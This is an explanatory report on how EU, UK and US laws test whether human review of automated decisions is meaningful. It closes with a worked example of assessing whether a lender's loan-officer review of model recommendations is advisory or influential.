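Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. For years credit agencies could argue that the rule did not apply to them because they only supplied a score, while lenders could argue that it did not apply to them because an employee made the decision.

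The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the agency's half of this argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A lender in Germany had refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained the method in general terms but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. The data protection authority declined to act against SCHUFA, and the German court that heard her challenge asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

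The Court held that an agency's calculation of a credit score is itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability. It also relied on the German court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection, because the lender would usually be unable to explain the score, and the agency, which could, would have no duty to do so under the rules on automated decisions.

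The judgment applies the rule to some influential outputs, although the word "solely" seems to limit it to autonomous ones. The court treated the score itself as a decision and the lender's refusal as its effect, so the involvement of a human employee at the bank does not by itself take the score outside the rule.

"Draws strongly" has no numerical threshold, and the Court relied on agreement between the score and the lender's decisions. A lender that refuses almost everyone with a low score could still claim to judge each file independently. That would be hard to believe if it had little other information, but more plausible if it collected payslips and spoke to applicants. The test can also give different answers for different scores. If a lender refuses nearly everyone with a low score but examines the other applications carefully, it draws strongly on the score only for the low-scoring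 applicants.

The ruling concerned a score from an outside agency. If the bank builds its own model, the same company produces the score and makes the decision, so there is no gap in legal protection between two companies. A court would have to decide whether the bank's refusal was itself based solely on automated processing. *SCHUFA* suggests that a court would be sceptical of an officer who almost never departs from a low score, but the ruling did not decide that question.

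### California's higher threshold

California's rules on automated decisions, made under its consumer privacy law, also apply from 1 January 2027. They cover technology that uses personal information to "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), technology substantially replaces human decision-making when a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision on that basis.

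The careful loan officer meets all three requirements, so California's rules would not cover the bank's use of the model in his cases. The officer with sixty applications has the knowledge and the authority, but he does not analyse the file. On a strict reading, the model has substantially replaced him, and the rules apply even though he signs every refusal. California's threshold can therefore cover influential systems as well as autonomous ones. As under Colorado's Standard 2, which uses very similar criteria, the difficulty is finding out whether the analysis took place. Colorado's presumption at least puts the burden of showing this on the business.

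The tests would probably give these results for the four versions of the loan system. The Article 22 column assumes that an outside agency supplies the score.

| Level | Colorado, Standard 1 | Colorado, Standard 2 | California | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | No | No | No | No | No |
| Advisory | Probably | Probably not | No | Probably not | Yes |
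| Influential | Yes | Yes, if the evidence shows how the officer worked | Yes, on the same condition | Probably, if low scores nearly always lead to refusal | Yes |
| Autonomous | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

California and Colorado also impose different duties. A business covered by California's rules must give a detailed notice before it uses the system, and in many cases must let people opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Colorado requires a simpler advance notice, and most of its duties arise only after an adverse outcome. But Colorado's Act applies to organisations of any size, including non-profits, while California exempts businesses that fall below all three of its thresholds for revenue and use of personal data.

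### Is Colorado's threshold too low?

Business groups argue that the Act covers too much. CCIA (2026), which represents technology companies, calls a "non-de minimis factor" a significantly lower threshold than California's. It asked that general-purpose AI tools be presumed to fall outside the Act where a person keeps full authority, even if that person refers to the output. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* says that Colorado's definitions are broader than those in the GDPR and Connecticut's law, and warns that they could cover ordinary business activity. The Chamber's later *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) urged the Department to narrow the presumption.

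AFSA (2026), a trade association for consumer lenders, argued that Standard 1 would treat nearly every output of a credit model as material, even where independent factors drove the decision. That prediction seems right. If almost every refusal then carries a notice that software played a part, applicants will learn little from it. A bank will also have the same paperwork whether or not its officers are careful, so it may lose a reason to pay for careful ones.

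SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, wanted the rules to recognise that software does not materially influence a decision when it only selects cases for human review. The argument holds for some applicants, because an officer who is sent an unusual application without a reason can judge it afresh. But the officer may treat the referral itself as a warning, and the applications the software does not refer go ahead without any human judgement. A blanket exclusion would not account for either effect.

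The consumer groups EPIC (a privacy organisation), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay instead called for stronger rules in comments submitted for the October hearing. The case for a low threshold begins with Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's observation that an output will be more than a negligible factor in most situations, since businesses would otherwise have no reason to use the tool. AFSA's prediction that nearly every credit score would count may therefore accurately describe what credit scores do.

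A low threshold also weakens the incentive to install a nominal reviewer, because a signature alone would achieve nothing under Standard 1. The bank would need evidence such as a judgement recorded before the output appeared, so the officer would have to form one.

The harm from including too many decisions depends on what the law then requires. Colorado's Act does not prohibit scoring or demand that a person make every decision. A lender that already sends refusal notices under federal credit law can use the same notice if it also meets the state's requirements. The woman with the old phone bill could benefit considerably, because she might learn that software had used the payment record, correct it, and ask someone to look again. Under a higher threshold, she would lose those rights under the Act if the bank persuaded the regulator that its officer had analysed her file, even if he had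 relied on the same outdated record.

Light duties do not justify an unlimited threshold, and Standard 1 would make it hard for even a very good reviewer to show independence after seeing an output. The stronger argument is for a low threshold with a presumption that a business can rebut at reasonable cost, for instance by taking a random sample of cases and recording reviewers' judgements before they see the output. However, none of the rebuttal evidence in the August notice refers to samples, and the drafts' tests apply to the individual decision. A bank could show that its officers seldom change their minds after seeing an output and still have no evidence about the one refusal an applicant disputes.

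Even where the Act clearly applies, the applicant may not learn how much the software mattered. The August draft rules suggest telling a tenant that an automated system produced a score for her deposit and that an employee reviewed it. A notice worded this way would be true of both loan officers. The interim draft requires a specific and accurate description of the software's role, including the part any human reviewers played. The August draft went further by treating a business as noncompliant if it cannot explain how an output materially influenced a decision. A bank that has never compared its officers' decisions with and without the score would struggle to explain this.

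## Legal tests for whether human review counts

Some rules set conditions for the reviewer instead of a threshold for the output. They specify what a person must know, examine and be free to do before a decision counts as more than automated. Some laws exempt a bank from the duties attached to automated decisions if its officers meet these conditions, while others require the bank to provide a proper review.

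### "Solely" and the token gesture

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing". In joint guidelines on automated decision-making, finalised in February 2018, European data protection regulators said that an organisation cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. Oversight has to be more than a token gesture, so the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

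The phrase about actual influence is hard to apply, because a careful officer who agrees with a good model also leaves its results unchanged. The other conditions suggest that regulators would accept him, since he read the file and could have changed the decision. They would not accept the officer with sixty applications, who has the same authority but doesn't consider the data.

Article 22 also provides for human review as a remedy. If a bank relies on a contract or on explicit consent to make a solely automated decision, the applicant can give her side, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene. A nominal reviewer would defeat the purpose of that right.

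### Uber and Ola in Amsterdam

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to human review on 4 April 2023, in drivers' cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software flagged signs of fraud. Uber argued that people had made these decisions, because employees on its risk team investigated the flags and two of them had to agree before closing an account. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021.

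The Court of Appeal held that Uber had failed to show that its employees' part in deactivating drivers' accounts was much more than a symbolic act. Uber had not explained what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and the drivers had not had a chance to talk to them before losing their accounts. The drivers could not have supplied this evidence, so the result depended on what Uber could prove about its own staff.

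Two signatures are weak evidence of independent judgement if both reviewers relied on the same software flag. Suppose each reviewer alone would accept 40 per cent of false accusations. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept only 16 per cent. If both trusted the software in the same cases, they would still accept 40 per cent, so the second reviewer would catch no additional errors.

The Ola ruling, which was less about reviewers, ordered the company to explain how it used drivers' earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores" in automated decisions. In October 2023, a district court found that Uber had not fully complied with the order to explain its own decisions, and held it liable for €584,000 in penalties.

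### The UK's statutory wording

The United Kingdom has written the regulators' idea into law. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test has to consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. The government can also specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

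Under the same Act, less depends on whether human review counts. A UK company may now make most significant decisions automatically if it informs people and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A lender that wants to automate refusals therefore has less reason to pretend that a person reviews them than it would under the EU's rule, which prohibits such decisions by default. It could still misclassify its system by accident, as many of the employers in the ICO's evidence seem to have done.

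### Colorado's name for nominal review

The GDPR covers nominal human review through a broad reading of the word "solely". The Colorado Department of Law's *Colorado Privacy Act Rules*, in effect since July 2023, put it in a separate category. The categories determine whether someone can opt out of profiling used in decisions about matters such as housing, insurance and jobs.

| Category | What the person does | Can the business refuse an opt-out? |
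|---|---|---|
| Solely automated | Nothing: there is no human review, oversight, involvement or intervention | No |
| Human reviewed | Reviews the processing, but without the engagement that the next category requires | No |
| Human involved | Meaningfully considers the data used or the output, and has authority to change or influence the outcome | Yes, if it explains why |

The loan officers illustrate the categories, although many banks are exempt from Colorado's privacy law. The officer with sixty applications to clear belongs in the middle category. He is present, so the process is not "solely automated", but the rules expressly exclude looking at an output "with no meaningful consideration" from human involvement. An applicant has the same right to opt out as if there were no officer. The middle category also includes some arrangements that are autonomous on the four-word scale, such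 as a manager looking over a batch of refusals after they take effect.

The highest category is easier to reach than its name suggests. The person must consider the available data *or* any output of the processing, so an officer who thinks hard about the 14 per cent score without opening the credit file arguably qualifies. He also needs only the authority to "influence" the outcome, which an employee could have even if a manager makes the final decision.

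A business that refuses an opt-out on this ground must describe in plain language the human's role, the logic of the profiling, and how the profiling is used in the decision. This gives the applicant an account to challenge. But the business is the first to classify its own reviewers, and if it puts them in the highest category, it may keep profiling people who object.

### California's conditions

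California's rules on automated decisions require more of the reviewer, who must analyse the output together with any other relevant information. An officer who considers only the score would therefore fail this test if the file contained a relevant receipt.

The requirement here is knowledge, whereas Colorado's 2026 Act, discussed below, requires training. An officer can complete a course without understanding that 14 per cent is an estimate for people with similar records, and another may have learned this from years in the job without any certificate. Knowledge is closer to what matters, but an inspector would have to test the officer to find out whether he has it.

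In many cases, a business can also avoid offering an opt-out by providing an appeal. The person who hears the appeal must consider what the applicant submits and have authority to overturn the decision. The appeal happens after the decision, so it does not make the original refusal a human decision.

### Review on request in Colorado

Colorado's 2026 Act, SB 26-189, lets a refused applicant request "meaningful human review" after the decision. As Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner point out, the Act has no general exception for decisions that a human has reviewed. In California, by contrast, the loan officer's careful review takes the bank outside the rules altogether.

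The Colorado General Assembly defined that review by who carries it out and how. The bank has to designate someone with authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and this person must:

- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- have training in conducting the review;
- not "default to the system output";
- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the kinds of data that went into it and the main factors behind it.

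The last condition does not require the software's maker to reveal source code or trade secrets, but the maker must give the bank instructions for meaningful review where that applies. The applicant's separate right to correct inaccurate data does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. The woman with the old phone bill could have the payment record corrected, but she could not demand that the bank change 14 per cent to 8. She would need the reviewer to reconsider the decision.

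The requirement to consider "primary evidence" closes the gap in the older privacy rules, because a reviewer who looks only at the output does not meet it. The same reviewer can therefore count under one set of rules but not the other. FPF, a privacy think tank, asked the Department to ease the tensions between the two laws, including by streamlining people's rights under them.

#### What the August draft added

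The Colorado Department of Law's draft rules of August 2026 included measures to protect reviewers from the pressures that make review a formality. Where feasible, the reviewer could not be the person who made the original decision or that person's subordinate. Senior management could not steer the result, and the business had to protect the reviewer from retaliation. Reviewers also had to know enough about the subject to recognise when more evidence would help.

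The draft would bar automated decision-making technology from assisting in the review. This would stop a bank from using the same model to check its own decision, but it is hard to reconcile with another part of the draft, under which a meaningful review could consist of correcting the software and running the decision again if the applicant's request suggested a malfunction. The ban might also not cover a tool that only summarises the file, because the Act excludes some of those tools from its definition of the technology.

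The draft's examples show how much could depend on what the applicant writes. In one, software leads a property company not to renew a tenant's lease because of past violations, and the tenant sends proof of having been cleared by investigations. The reviewer has to read this proof, because the software never had it and running the software again would be pointless. In another, a shop's software refuses a customer a store card. The reviewer confirms that the software worked properly and that her credit score was below the cut-off, but does not have to examine the underlying evidence.

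The store-card example is hard to reconcile with the Act's own requirement to consider primary evidence. It also shows the risk that, if the loan applicant writes only that the refusal was unfair, the reviewer could just confirm that the model worked and that 14 per cent is above 10. The reviewer has to consider the phone bill if she mentions it and attaches the receipt, but she can do that only if the bank's notice has told her that the bill mattered.

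Under the draft, a full reversal indicates that a review was meaningful. A reversal is a reasonable hint, but a reviewer could reverse decisions carelessly, and a reviewer who studied the file may rightly confirm the refusal. The draft's requirement to give reasons specific to the evidence is more useful, because a reviewer could not meet it by repeating the model's general logic.

Mondaq reports that the Department refined the human-review duties in October and adopted the final rules in November. The August text therefore shows what regulators considered, but a bank should not treat it as the law.

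#### When review is too expensive

The Act requires a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". According to the National Law Review, the relevant factors under the adopted rules include the potential harm to the consumer, the cost and technical feasibility of the review, and whether qualified staff are available. A company that declines a review on these grounds must support its decision with specific evidence. The August draft went further by presuming review to be reasonable when the harm was a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as housing.

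Business groups worried about the cost. Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, complained that the Department had published no quantitative analysis of it. He named human review as an obligation with especially high impact, and asked that the duties apply no sooner than twelve months after the final rules, or else that the Department allow a grace period or staged dates. The Department had said only that enforcement would focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", which might not cover a bank whose reviewers are merely hurried.

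Reviewing refusals only on request takes much less staff time than reviewing them all. Suppose a bank refuses 20,000 applicants a year, 5 per cent of them ask for a review, and each review takes two hours. Its staff would spend 2,000 hours a year on reviews, compared with 40,000 if they reviewed every refusal. But if one refusal in ten was wrong, and wrongly refused applicants were no more likely than others to ask for a review, even perfect reviewers would correct only 100 of the 2,000 mistakes, because the other 1,900 applicants would not have used their right to a review.

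### Awareness under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, whatever their influence on a particular decision. The provider has to design the system so that its overseers can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider also has to enable overseers to "remain aware" of "automation bias", particularly when the system makes recommendations and people decide.

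A provider might try to meet this last duty with an on-screen warning and a page in the manual. An officer could read and believe both and still sign sixty refusals in an afternoon, which is too many to review carefully.

Laux and Ruschemeier make a related objection in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, arguing that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They also question whether requiring awareness of the bias is enough. The organisation that uses the system mostly controls the context. Article 26 covers part of this by requiring that organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could include a manageable caseload, though the article sets no number.

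In the provider's defence, a software company cannot dictate how many applications a bank gives each officer. Providers also could not meet a legal duty to eliminate automation bias, because researchers have found no reliable way to do it. They could meet a narrower duty to test the system with reviewers and publish how many wrong outputs the reviewers accept, which would be more informative than a warning.

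Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list. With some exceptions for police and border work, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate verification addresses part of the problem with paired reviewers, because the second person cannot simply follow the first, but both can still follow the software.

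### Individual review of insurance denials in Arizona

Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires a health insurer's medical director to individually review any denial of a claim or prior authorisation request on grounds of medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source, including software.

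The word "individually" addresses the batch signing that ProPublica reported at Cigna, since an insurer could not easily describe a signature on several hundred denials as several hundred individual reviews. The law might not have covered those denials, though, because Cigna's process matched procedures to diagnoses, and an insurer could argue that this was not a judgement about medical necessity.

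"Solely" has the same weakness here as in Article 22. A director who reads the recommendation and glances at a diagnosis code has not relied solely on the recommendation. The separate requirement of independent judgement should disqualify his review, but his signed form would look the same as that of a colleague who spent ten minutes on the patient's history. The law applies only to denials, so insurers can still approve claims automatically, which makes sense if its purpose is to protect patients.

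### What an inspector can check

Most of these laws combine conditions that leave written records with conditions about how someone thinks. An inspector visiting the bank could determine in an afternoon whether some of these conditions were met.

| Condition | Where it appears | What documents can show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the decision | EU guidelines, California, both Colorado laws | Job descriptions and software permissions | Whether using the authority gets staff into trouble |
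| Training or knowledge | EU guidelines, California, Colorado's 2026 Act, AI Act | Course records and test results | Whether the reviewer applies it when busy |
| Information about the system | Colorado's 2026 Act, AI Act | Manuals and screen designs | Whether the reviewer understood it |
| Independence from the first decision-maker | Colorado's August draft | The names and positions of both people | Informal pressure to agree |
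| Consideration of the evidence | EU guidelines, California, Colorado's 2026 Act | Which files the reviewer opened, and for how long | Whether anything in them could have changed the answer |
| Independent judgement, or not defaulting to the output | Colorado's 2026 Act, Arizona | Very little | How the reviewer reached the decision |

Businesses will find it easiest to supply the evidence in the upper rows. The Polish job centres could have documented their counsellors' authority well, since the software let every counsellor change the profile. Evidence about behaviour is scarcer. In *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter article for recruiters, Staney (2026) advises that an employer contesting Colorado's presumption of influence will need to show what else the decision-maker looked at and how much time they had, as well as their authority to disagree.

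The August draft would have required businesses to record when each review took place, what evidence was available, and whether the reviewer changed the output, along with a written justification. A recorded time of two seconds can rule out careful review, but a longer time cannot confirm it, because the officer may have left the file open while doing something else. A written justification is also weaker evidence than it looks if a language model drafted it, since GPT-4o readily produced arguments for opposite readings of the same scan report.

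A pattern across cases can show whether the reviewer defaulted to the output, even though agreement in a single case can't. For example, two banks might each receive 1,000 requests for review, 200 of them with new documents attached, and reverse 30 refusals.

| | Bank 1 | Bank 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals among 200 requests with new documents | 28 (14%) | 6 (3%) |
| Reversals among 800 requests without them | 2 (0.25%) | 24 (3%) |
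| Total reversals | 30 | 30 |

Bank 1's reviewers seem to respond to evidence. In bank 2, attaching a document made no difference to an applicant's chances, which suggests the reviewers gave the documents little weight. There could be an innocent explanation, such as mostly irrelevant documents, so the inspector would have to read some of them. Both banks could have the same training certificates, written authority and reversal rate.

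## How to classify a system in use

Under many laws, the organisation that will bear the duties makes the first classification of an AI system, and a lower level usually brings fewer duties. An employer that decides its hiring software only assists its recruiters may avoid an audit, a published report and notices to applicants. If it classifies the software too high, it pays for unnecessary compliance every year, but if nobody checks, it faces no penalty for classifying it too low. Self-assigned levels therefore tend to drift downward even when everyone involved is honest.

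### Local Law 144

The best-studied example is New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which covers tools that use machine learning or similar methods to score, classify or recommend people for a job or promotion. It applies only if the employer uses the output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". An independent auditor must have audited the tool for bias within the past year, comparing how often it favours people of different sexes and ethnic groups. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

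The city's final rule says that an output substantially assists or replaces discretion in any of three situations:

- The employer relies on it alone and considers nothing else.
- It carries more weight than any other single criterion.
- The employer uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's decision.

The second condition depends on how the employer counts its criteria. Suppose a software score makes up 40 per cent of a candidate's total and an interview makes up 60 per cent. The interview weighs more, so the condition is not met. If the employer instead lists the interview as two criteria, technical and personal, worth 30 per cent each, the software becomes the heaviest criterion and the law applies, even though every candidate's total could stay the same. An employer that never sets weights has no figures to compare.

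The recruiter who reads only the top 50 of 1,000 ranked applications seems to meet the first condition for the other 950, since she considered nothing about them except their rank. The rule also gives an example of an employer that needs an audit even though its tool only screens CVs at an early stage. But an employer that thinks only about how the recruiter chose among the 50 could easily conclude that the law does not apply.

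*Auditing Work* (2024) examined how this definition worked in practice through interviews with 16 auditors and other specialists. It reports that industry lobbying narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. Two employers could also use the same model from the same vendor and reach different conclusions about whether the law covered them. That is reasonable in principle, because authority depends on use, but each employer judges its own use, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that judgment.

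#### What researchers could and could not find

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 Cornell University students searched 391 employers' websites in late 2023, a few months after enforcement began. They spent up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined applicant might. After checking the students' findings and writing to employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices about the use of such tools. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit.

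The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have sent notices directly to applicants, which the students could not see because they did not apply for jobs. The sample also came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for cases in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one.

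Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One company published an audit with a disclaimer that, in its opinion, the law did not cover its tool. Another said it used hiring tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City, which shows that the law can change what an employer does as well as how it describes itself.

Employers also had a reason not to publish bad results. Local Law 144 sets no limit on how unequal a tool's results may be, but a published audit could help someone sue under other discrimination laws. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum penalty for not complying at $547,500 a year. An employer that saw a 2 per cent chance of paying that much would have an expected penalty of $10,950, which might be less than the cost of an audit, even without the risk of a lawsuit. Some auditors said that clients had paid for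 audits of tools covered by the law and then declined to post them. Only nine of the 386 published ratios comparing groups fell below 0.8, the usual warning level. That is consistent with employers withholding bad results, but fair tools would produce the same pattern.

More audits appeared later. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all 116 that they knew to be public by early November 2024. But nobody can calculate a compliance rate from that number without knowing how many employers use tools that the law covers.

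#### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces New York City's AI hiring law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff counted problems rather than companies, so the figure does not imply that 17 companies broke the law.

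The comparison also provides little information about employers that had classified themselves as outside the law, because all 32 companies had already published audits (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The more relevant finding, reported in the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), is that the department did not consistently use the technical help available to it when deciding whether a tool fell under the law.

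The department also received very few complaints, and 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to the city's information line never reached the department. Even a working line would be of limited help, because applicants who don't know that software ranked them have no reason to complain about it. The department agreed to adopt ten of the audit's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to set up a process for finding violations beyond complaints, and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, though with so few complaints and reviews it would have seen little evidence either way.

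Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the department announced a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists in September 2026, along with a policy statement that autumn on harmful uses of algorithms. The division could test employers' claims about their own tools if the department assigns it that work.

### Putting a claimed exemption on record

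An employer in New York that decides its tool is exempt does not have to tell anyone. Other rules at least require organisations to put such a claim in writing.

Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a provider that claims an exemption for a system on the high-risk list must document its reasons before selling the system, register the system in an EU database, and show the documents to the authorities on request. The rules for listed systems were postponed and now apply from 2 December 2027. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the provider assesses its own system, and national authorities supervise. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them.

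The point about marketing is useful outside the EU too. A vendor may tell customers that its software "decides in seconds" and tell a regulator that it only supports staff. An assessor can compare the two descriptions before testing the software.

US federal agencies apply a "principal basis" test. Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* quotes the government's definition of high-impact AI, which covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with legal or other significant effects. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the previous administration used the same phrase to define AI that affects people's rights.

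The U.S. government presumes that some AI uses are high-impact, including some in hiring. An agency can conclude that a particular use does not meet the definition, for instance because the output is not a principal basis for the decision. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, from the government's personnel office (OPM), then requires an official to notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing. The classification also affects what the public can see. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB), requires agencies to report each high-impact use individually but allows them to certify common uses of commercial software together.

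A "principal basis" is a high threshold, because an output that ranks second to the case file does not meet it but could still change the outcome of close decisions. The written notice makes someone answerable for the agency's judgement, but it may rest only on a job description.

Under the United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies publish descriptions of tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or that deal with the public directly. Each record describes how the tool fits into the process and what human review takes place. Unlike a memo in an agency's files, the record is open for outsiders to read and question. But the public body writes it, and a description of a review step does not show how often the reviewer catches a mistake.

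Any such register also depends on people admitting that a tool exists. A 2026 follow-up by the State Comptroller found that New York City still lacked a complete inventory of its agencies' AI tools, relied on the agencies to report them, and assessed risks voluntarily, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city was to have a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June, but by late summer it had budgeted for six positions and announced little else.

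### A procedure

A written claim is worth more if it rests on evidence of what reviewers do. An assessor can gather that evidence in eight steps:

1. Name the decision, including whom it affects and when it takes effect.
2. Map every path from an incoming case to an outcome, and count the cases on each.
3. Mark a path as autonomous if no person judges the individual case before the outcome takes effect.
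4. On the other paths, have reviewers decide a random sample of cases before they see the output, and plant known errors in their ordinary work.
5. Check how long reviewers spend on a case and which documents they open.
6. Assign a level to each path.
7. Record the evidence, the date and the assessor's name.
8. Repeat the assessment when the model, the workload or the staff change.

This order saves effort, because the map often settles much of the question before anyone runs a test. Before step 4, the assessor should also write down which results would support which level. Otherwise an organisation can look at a disappointing result and decide it was good enough.

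A path on which software only displays records may be informational, but the assessor should first check whether the software selects or summarises those records in a way that changes decisions.

### A lender that says its model is advisory

Suppose a lender with twelve loan officers calls its loan model advisory because "our officers make the decisions". The lender received 12,000 applications in the last three months. All figures in this example are invented.

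The decision is whether an applicant gets the loan she asked for, and it takes effect when the lender sends its answer. The assessor works backwards from each outcome to look for an officer's decision behind it, and finds none for 7,500 applications.

| Path | Applications | Level before any test |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk under 3 per cent, so software approves | 5,000 | Autonomous |
| Estimated risk over 30 per cent, so software refuses | 1,800 | Autonomous |
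| Software can't read a document, so it closes the application after 14 days | 700 | Autonomous |
| Software recommends approval and an officer decides | 3,000 | Advisory or influential |
| Software recommends refusal and an officer decides | 1,500 | Advisory or influential |

The lender's description can therefore be true of at most 37.5 per cent of applications. The managers knew about the automatic approvals and refusals, which they considered "clear cases". They had overlooked the 700 closed applications because nobody at the lender counted them as refusals, though those applicants did not get a loan either.

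#### The decide-first sample

The assessor draws 900 applications at random from the 4,500 that go to officers. For these, the screen hides the software's recommendation until the officer has recorded a decision. The sample mixes both kinds of recommendation so officers can't guess which one is hidden.

| | Software recommended refusal | Software recommended approval |
|---|---|---|
| Applications in the sample | 300 | 600 |
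| Officer first disagreed | 45 | 18 |
| Officer then adopted the recommendation | 33 (73%) | 6 (33%) |
| Share of outcomes that changed | 11% | 1% |

If the refusal sample is typical, the recommendation turns about 165 approvals into refusals every three months. Some of those changes may have corrected officers' mistakes, but the sample doesn't show how many.

#### The planted errors

To test whether officers reject wrong recommendations, the assessor prepares 60 applications that the software wrongly recommends refusing. Each is a copy of a closed application with identifying details changed, and includes a document that clearly rebuts the reason given for refusal. In one, the reason is an unpaid phone bill, but the file contains a receipt for the payment. Two senior underwriters, working separately and without seeing the recommendations, have both concluded that the lender's policy calls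 for approving each application.

Each officer receives five of these over the three months, mixed in with real applications. The officers catch 15 of the 60, or 25 per cent, and refuse the other 45.

Because 60 is a small sample, the officers' usual catch rate could be somewhat higher or lower. The 95 per cent Wilson interval, a standard way to express that uncertainty for a proportion, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*·√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*),

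where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of errors, and *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 0.25 and *n* = 60, it runs from about 16 to 37 per cent.

The software's logs show that officers spent an average of four minutes on an application, when a full check takes about ten. They opened the decisive document in 20 of the 60 planted cases and caught 14 of those errors. They caught one error in the 40 cases where they left it closed. Most of the failures happened because officers never opened the document, so more time or a better screen might help more than another course on automation bias. If the lender forces everyone to open the document, it should not expect the same 70 per cent catch rate, because the officers who opened it unprompted may have been the more careful ones.

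### What 15 out of 60 supports

Before the test, the assessor and the lender agreed to classify the refusal path as advisory if the whole interval lay above 50 per cent and as influential if it lay below. With 60 errors, "advisory" required at least 38 catches and "influential" at most 22. A result from 23 to 37 would have left the level undetermined. The test recorded 15 catches, so the refusal path is influential, and the lender should stop calling it advisory.

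To see how many of the 45 wrong refusals the recommendation caused, the assessor gives the same 60 files to comparable officers at another branch, who see no recommendation. They wrongly refuse 12, or 20 per cent, compared with 75 per cent among the officers who saw "refuse". The recommendation seems to account for about 55 percentage points, give or take roughly 15. If the second group had wrongly refused 70 per cent, the review would still have protected few applicants, but mainly because of the officers' own judgement rather than the software's influence.

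The number of real applicants the lender wrongly refuses depends on how often the model is wrong, as well as on the catch rate. If 2 per cent of the model's 1,500 refusal recommendations are mistaken, officers who catch a quarter of the mistakes let through about 22 in three months, or about 112 if 10 per cent are mistaken. Officers may also catch a smaller share of the model's natural errors if those are subtler than the planted ones.

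Using the test to rank the officers would also be unfair. An officer who caught one error out of five has a Wilson interval of about 4 to 62 per cent, so they could be among the worst or the best. The overall interval is probably a little too narrow, because the formula treats the 60 results as independent when they came from only twelve people.

And the test can't settle an individual dispute, for which a refused applicant would need the record of her own case.

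### Levels and dates

The lender now has enough evidence to replace its single label.

| Path | Level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic approvals, refusals and closures | Autonomous | No officer's decision in 7,500 cases |
| Recommended refusals | Influential | 15 of 60 planted errors caught, 73% of first disagreements abandoned |
| Recommended approvals | Unknown, treated as influential | 6 of 18 first disagreements abandoned, no planted errors yet |

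The approval path remains unknown because it produced only 18 disagreements, so the true switch rate could be anywhere from about 16 to 56 per cent. The assessor also has not tested whether officers notice a false payslip when the software recommends a loan. The lender could run that test next.

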